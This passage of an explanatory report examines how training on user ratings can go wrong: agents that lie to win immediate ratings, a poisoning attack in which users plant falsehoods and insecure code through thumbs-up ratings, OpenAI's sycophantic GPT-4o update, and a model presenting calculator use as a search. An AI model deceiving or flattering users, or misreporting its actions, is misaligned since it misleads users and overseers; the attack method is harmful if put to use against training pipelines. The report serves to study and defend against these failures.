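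Giving the models personal information increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. This is evidence against the fear that a model gains much by tailoring political arguments to each person. It is weaker evidence against the targeting Williams and colleagues found, in which the agent used what it knew about a user to decide whether to behave harmfully at all. Hackenburg and colleagues also told their models to persuade, so their results show what optimising for persuasion can achieve, not what training on ordinary ratings would produce.

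### Asking for the rating after the outcome

Deception works best when the rating comes before the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore had raters learn the outcome first. The difference is between two averages:

immediate rating ≈ E[U | what the user believes after the conversation]

later rating ≈ E[U | what happens]

U is the value of the purchase. In a simplified version of the shopping task, it is 1 if the product meets the customer's requirement, −1 if it does not, and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the agent falsely claims that one television has it and the customer is 90% sure this is true, the immediate rating averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0. If the customer rates after delivery instead, the false claim scores −1, which is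 lower than the honest answer's 0.

In simulated shopping, training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied at first, while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. When raters saw a simulated outcome before judging, both satisfaction and real value rose. In a study with human participants, models trained on these later ratings also led to better choices and higher satisfaction.

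A shop could ask for ratings a week after the refund instead of simulating the outcome, but fewer customers would answer and training would have to wait. Later ratings are also less effective against an agent that changes what people want. For example, someone who has given up on a trip to New York may still be content with that decision a week later.

### Users who plant false information

Users can also influence the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can plant false information in a model that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The paper assumes an attacker with an ordinary account, who can write prompts and rate replies but can't access the training system. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes states a chosen falsehood, then gives those replies a thumbs-up.

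In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 ratings for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO. After the attack, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal on as many as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the attack.

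The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do little to contradict the falsehood, so a company cannot count on a large user base to dilute an attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the usual volumes of malicious ratings, it reverted to its earlier knowledge about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was the exception, with just 200 malicious ratings leading the model to include a known security flaw in 60% of its solutions. This may be because choosing between two familiar ways of writing code is easier to learn than a new fact.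 Insecure code is also the most worrying case, because the code works and a programmer may never notice the flaw.

These experiments used small open models and did not filter out suspicious ratings. Training with DPO instead of KTO also produced much smaller effects, about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. Commercial systems may therefore be harder to attack, but a company that trains on unfiltered user ratings should not assume that its own system is.

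### Account limits, outlier detection and review

Hillel and colleagues call for better auditing of user feedback. Three defences follow from the way the attack works.

| Defence | What it makes harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on ratings per account | One person supplying hundreds of ratings | Attackers can open more accounts |
| Outlier detection | Many similar ratings from a few accounts | Unusual but honest users look suspicious |
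| Review before training | Rewarding falsehoods that a reviewer can check | Plausible falsehoods and subtle code flaws |

If a company uses at most two ratings from each account per update, an attacker needs 50 accounts to supply 100 ratings. Training on a random sample of ratings also helps, because the attack depends on the absolute number of malicious ratings used in training. A company that keeps 1% of its ratings would keep only about one of the attacker's 100.

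Outlier detection can be useful even if most of the accounts it flags are honest. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the honest accounts. Only 8% of the flagged accounts are malicious, but the company can discard the ratings from all 1,089 and lose little useful data. Discarding them is riskier if the honest accounts have something in common. For example, if many belong to speakers of a less common language, the next version of the model will learn less about what those people need. Filtering out unreliable visitors did help Meta's BlenderBot team.

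Reviewers can find a coordinated attack more easily if they group similar replies first. A random sample of 50 ratings has only about a 40% chance of including one of 100 malicious ratings among 10,000, but 100 positively rated replies about the same unknown animal would stand out as a cluster. Reviewers should also be wary of replies that mostly repeat text from the user's own prompt, because a thumbs-up on such a reply is weak evidence about the model's usual answers. For code, a security scanner can check every positively rated example.

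Account limits and outlier detection do little to stop an agent from gaming its feedback, because the users it misleads are ordinary customers who each leave a few sincere ratings. Reviewing the agent's replies can help with this problem and with users who steer the model, but only if the reviewer knows what kind of influence to look for and has information the rater lacked, such as the booking tool's error message.

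A company can also limit the damage during training. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that all the attacks it studied on reward models failed when the reward model's preference for the planted content was below a certain strength. Developers could therefore test a reward model on true and false versions of sensitive claims before using it. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that stopping training early weakened attacks that used malicious training examples, though the model also learns less from honest users.

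## Deciding whether a higher metric means a better agent

A model that has learned to please its raters will also do well in any test that asks users what they like, so a company needs other evidence before releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after a favourable A/B test. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

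### How OpenAI built and released the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one model. Training uses several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

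The April update combined changes to ChatGPT's memory of users, the age of the training data and the use of feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Changes that look safe separately can fail when combined. For example, suppose the total reward is the primary reward plus *w* times the thumbs reward.

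| Reply | Primary reward | Thumbs reward |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one only if *w* is above 0.4, so a weight of 0.3 looks safe. If a second change raises the flattering reply's primary reward to 0.7, the candid reply still scores higher without the thumbs reward. But with the thumbs reward added at a weight of 0.3, the flattering reply scores 0.97 and the candid one 0.92.

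Before release, OpenAI put the model through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covers | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model comes across in conversation | Some found it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse, plus questions on topics such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
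| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and its numbers. It went with the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This removed much of the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident.

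OpenAI then changed its launch process so that problems such as deception or a bad personality can block a release even when the A/B test looks good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give expert testers more say, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

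### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested them on users. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Several important details come from employees the article does not name.

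| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Training included a new reward from thumbs | OpenAI |
| Some testers found the model slightly off | OpenAI, and one unnamed member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone |
| Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily | Four unnamed employees |
| The tone team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
| Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked | The article, without naming a source for this point |

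The Slack channel is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem outside the formal tests. If the three employees are right, some staff had already identified the problem when OpenAI released HH.

The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

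User preferences had shaped GPT-4o long before HH. ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers and asks which they prefer, and OpenAI trained on millions of these choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Unnamed people who worked on the model told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. The same versions did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Some staff had warned that relying too much on these preferences could make the model unsafe.

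### What the evidence shows about the cause

OpenAI's early assessment is that each of the combined changes may have contributed. It has not published a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs reward. With three changes, such a test would count the flattering replies that eight versions of the model, one for every combination of changes, give to the same requests. OpenAI tested each change alone, which needs only four versions but cannot reveal changes that do harm only together.

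The reward added in April cannot explain all of the flattery, because GG was already too agreeable a month before HH. Training on side-by-side choices could plausibly explain the rest. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an OpenAI designer who said the update also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The quick improvement after Sunday's change to the instructions fits that explanation, but is weak evidence because new instructions can suppress a habit that came from training.

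Meta's test of heart reactions is better evidence than the GPT-4o case that rewarding users' reactions can change a chatbot's manner, because the versions Meta tested differed only in the weight on hearts. The thumbs reward very probably contributed to the problem with GPT-4o, since agreeable answers tend to earn better ratings, but it is not known how much it contributed or whether it would have caused the problem alone.

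### What a small A/B test can miss

Users complained about HH's flattery as soon as OpenAI released it, so the flattery was not rare. A larger A/B test of the same kind would only have measured users' preference for HH more precisely. The test recorded how much people liked the model and how often they used ChatGPT, and flattery can raise both.

Size matters more for rare harms, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's delusion. If the old version causes a harm in a share p₁ of conversations and the new one in a share p₂, each group in the test needs about

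n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that the test reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time.

If the harm rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000 conversations, the bracket is about 0.00022 and the squared difference is 0.0000000004, so each group needs about 4.3 million conversations. That assumes someone can recognise every case without error. The detectors in the earlier false-alarm example would need far more data, as the last two rows show.

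| Change to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, from 1.0% to 1.1% of replies | 163,000 replies |
| Harm, from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000, perfect detection | 4.3 million conversations |
| The same harm, with a detector that catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 495 million conversations |
| The same harm, after a second check removes 95% of false alarms | 35 million conversations |

A test with 200,000 conversations in each group would therefore probably detect the rise in thumbs-up, provided each group contains at least that many replies. It would have only about a 9% chance of detecting the rise in harm, because the expected number of harmful cases is 20 in one group and 24 in the other. The company would probably see a significant rise in thumbs-up and no statistically significant rise in harm.

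The formula also treats conversations as independent, although one vulnerable person may have many bad ones. If each user has *m* conversations and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises from 4.3 million to about 8.2 million.

Counting affected users avoids this difficulty but still takes a large test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users in a sample analysed after GPT-5's release in August 2025. Detecting a 20% rise from that rate would take about 620,000 users in each group. ChatGPT has enough users for such a test, but OpenAI describes its A/B tests as small. The 0.07% also includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT, so the comparison needs random assignment.

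### Novelty and harms that appear later

A new version may do better at first because it is new, then lose or reverse its advantage as users get used to it. This is called a *novelty effect*. If a friendlier agent raises satisfaction by 4 points in the first week and 1 in the second, then lowers it by 2 in each later week, the average effect is a gain of 2.5 points over a two-week test but a loss of 1.1 points over ten weeks. A company can look for a novelty effect by plotting the change in satisfaction against the number of days since each user first saw the new version.

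Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted in Fortune, guessed that GPT-4o was like New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and then failed with customers. People comparing two answers may prefer the flattering one, but constant flattery becomes annoying. This would explain why comparisons favoured HH, though nobody has tested the explanation. It explains the daily return rates less well, because people in the A/B test who used HH every day could have got tired of the flattery too. Another possibility is that most users liked HH while a vocal minority hated it.

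Some harms take too long to appear in a short test. OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT with different settings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that using voice or text made no difference, but those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The trial did not assign people to heavy use, so lonely people may have used it more. Either way, a company that counts extra use as success would count its worst-off users as its biggest successes. As part of the same project, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months to see how their use changed.

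The researchers published the finding about heavy users in March 2025, a month before HH. They suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to three unnamed employees, some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, and the idea stalled for months. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August.

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH cannot account for most of these cases because it was ChatGPT's default for only a few days. The cases are more relevant to the versions that stayed in use, including GG, but it is impossible to tell from case reports how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

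### Checks that do not reuse the rewarded metric

If training rewards thumbs-up ratings, a rise in those ratings afterward mainly confirms that the training worked. The checks below use other evidence or limit the damage if the evidence is wrong. The last column is a judgement about what would have happened with HH, since OpenAI has published no such results for it.

| Check | What it would probably have done in April 2025 |
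|---|---|
| Audit of random replies | Revealed more flattery than in the previous version |
| Delayed outcomes | Revealed little before release, because they take weeks |
| A group kept on an old version | Revealed that GG had also become more flattering |
| Limits on other metrics | Blocked HH, if one of them measured sycophancy |
| Gradual release | Produced similar complaints with fewer people affected |
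| Rollback | Ended the exposure, but returned users to GG |

An audit can be small when the problem is common. If 10% of the old version's replies and 20% of the new version's are too flattering, reviewers need to grade only about 200 randomly chosen replies from each version to detect the difference with 80% power. The reviewers should not know which version wrote a reply, and they should not be the users it flatters, because people often mistake agreement for objectivity. OpenAI's expert testers noticed a similar problem informally, but a blind count would have given the company a number to weigh against the A/B result.

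Delayed outcomes, such as whether people regret a decision a month after asking for advice, depend less on the user's mood at the time. A survey about regret could not have stopped HH unless the A/B test had run for at least a month, but it could have revealed problems with GG, which was already in use. An early measure can replace a delayed one only if it meets the surrogate condition, and an extra daily visit to a flattering chatbot probably does not.

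Keeping a group on an old version for months also helps reveal slow drift. Suppose 10% of replies are too flattering at first, and each of five updates makes another 3% of replies too flattering. Each update may look acceptable compared with the previous version, and reviewers would need about 1,800 replies from each version to detect the change. After five updates the rate is 25%, and reviewers need only about 100 replies from each version to detect the difference from the original.

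The group has to include people who use the product normally, and the company has to measure something other than engagement. HH's users returned more often, so comparing return rates alone would have favoured it, at least at first. The drawbacks are that the company has to keep an old model running and the people in the group miss real improvements. If the old model turns out to be dangerous, the company should move them to a newer version.

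Limits on other metrics, often called *guardrails*, stop a release if something important gets worse. These limits have to allow for uncertainty. In the test with 20 and 24 cases of harm, the difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 fewer cases to 17 more, or from a 45% fall to an 85% rise. A company that will accept at most a 10% rise should require the top of the interval to be below 10%. This test fails that rule, so the company would need more data. OpenAI could not have applied such a rule to HH's sycophancy because its launch tests did not measure it.

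Gradual release limits how many people encounter a problem that the tests missed. OpenAI took HH from a small test to everyone in two days, then spent two more days watching the reaction. Stopping at 1% would still have exposed about 5 million weekly users to it, enough to produce plenty of complaints. But the A/B test was already a partial release, and its averages looked good. A slower release would have helped only if staff had read individual complaints at each stage and taken them seriously.

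A rollback also requires an earlier version that is good enough to use. GG had a milder form of the same fault, and if OpenAI had gone back further, the model would have lost some of its abilities. When an agent takes actions, a rollback stops new mistakes but cannot recover a refund already paid to the wrong customer.

### How companies test releases now

Software for comparing agents on live traffic is now a standard product. Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring software, released a general A/B testing product in April 2026 (Datadog, 2026). In November it added experiments to its agent-monitoring product, so that companies can compare versions of an agent on production traffic (InfoQ, *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability*, 2026). The metrics can include the agent's evaluation scores, cost and token use.

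The Datadog guide *From traces to experiments* (Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva) recommends testing a change on stored examples first and trying it on customers only if it passes. In its example, a support agent writes incomplete summaries of conversations with more than 15 messages, and 12% of those tickets reopen, compared with 6% of all tickets. Before the test begins, the team predicts that a new prompt will raise completeness from 68% to at least 83%, and sets limits on tone and delay.

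The reopened tickets are the more independent measure, because an AI judge may score completeness and a prompt can be tuned to raise the judge's scores. If the new prompt cut reopening from 12% to 9%, a test with about 1,600 tickets in each group would be enough to detect the change, and most companies could run one that size.

Virani and colleagues also recommend keeping each customer on the same version and deciding in advance when to stop the experiment. A team that checks the result at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it looks significant will find a false difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%. After release, the team keeps scoring a sample of live traffic with the same evaluators. Over many experiments, it can learn which offline scores predict live results. Virani and colleagues' advice to change one thing at a time would have made HH's fault easier to trace, but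 it would not by itself have revealed a fault that appears only when changes combine.

Companies can also buy tools for faster rollback. LaunchDarkly's AgentControl, introduced in May 2026, lets a company switch a running agent to another model or a fallback without redeploying the software. Help Net Security's *LaunchDarkly adds real-time controls for AI agents in production* (2026) reports the company's claim that changes take effect in under 200 milliseconds. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore GG, though ChatGPT is a much larger system than a typical support agent. In either case, someone first has to recognise that the agent is failing.

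Before releasing a model, OpenAI now also tries to predict its behaviour from real conversations, using the method described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations from users who allow this use, removes identifying details and deletes the last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and another model grades it for known kinds of misbehaviour. No user rates the replacement, so the new model gains nothing by charming users.

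The method is useful for spotting large changes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on several GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from difficult requests. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2.

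This method would probably have exposed HH's flattery if someone had included a grader for it. OpenAI had already told its models not to be sycophantic, so someone could have thought of adding one. But the method generates only one reply per conversation, so it would have missed much of the harm that builds up over a long exchange. It also cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

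For agents, the simulation has to imitate tools as well, because rerunning old commands on live systems could do damage. OpenAI used a model to simulate tool responses in 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. When that model had access to the code from the time of the session and a database of past tool results, another model could hardly distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

These forecasts now appear in release documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged the rise small enough to accept. It used a 10% significance level without adjusting for the number of categories, so about two in every 20 unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

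OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores on difficult cases taken from production do not estimate how often a failure happens in ordinary use. Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous flagship. OpenAI also monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, which may catch failures that the tests missed.

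Companies have also started to measure sycophancy directly. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists preliminary results in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones with GPT-5. In an October 2025 update, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. In a study of how people ask Claude for guidance, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. If Anthropic repeats this count on later models with the same grader, it can see whether they flatter less, regardless of their ratings, but not whether people are better off months later.

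OpenAI still uses feedback. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI also treats users returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Low's copy of the Wall Street Journal report. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that OpenAI balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

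The return rate is still the weak point in this approach. HH reportedly raised it, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo two months before Altman's had set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of 2025. People come back both to a chatbot that solves their problems and to one that flatters them, so OpenAI would need a separate measure of benefit to tell which it had built.
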